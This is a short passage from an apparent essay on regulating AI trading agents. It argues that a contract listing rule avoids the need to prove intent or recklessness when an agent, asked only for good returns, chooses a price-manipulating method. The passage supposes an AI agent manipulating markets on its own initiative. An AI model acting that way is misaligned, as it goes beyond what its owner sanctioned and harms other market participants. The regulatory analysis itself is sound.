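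A listing rule like this has an advantage when the trader is an AI agent, because it concerns the contract and the regulator doesn't have to establish what the agent meant to do or what its owner knew. To punish someone for manipulating a price, a US regulator generally has to prove intent, and under the broader ban on fraud it must show at least recklessness. Both are difficult to prove if the owner asked only for good returns and the agent chose the method.
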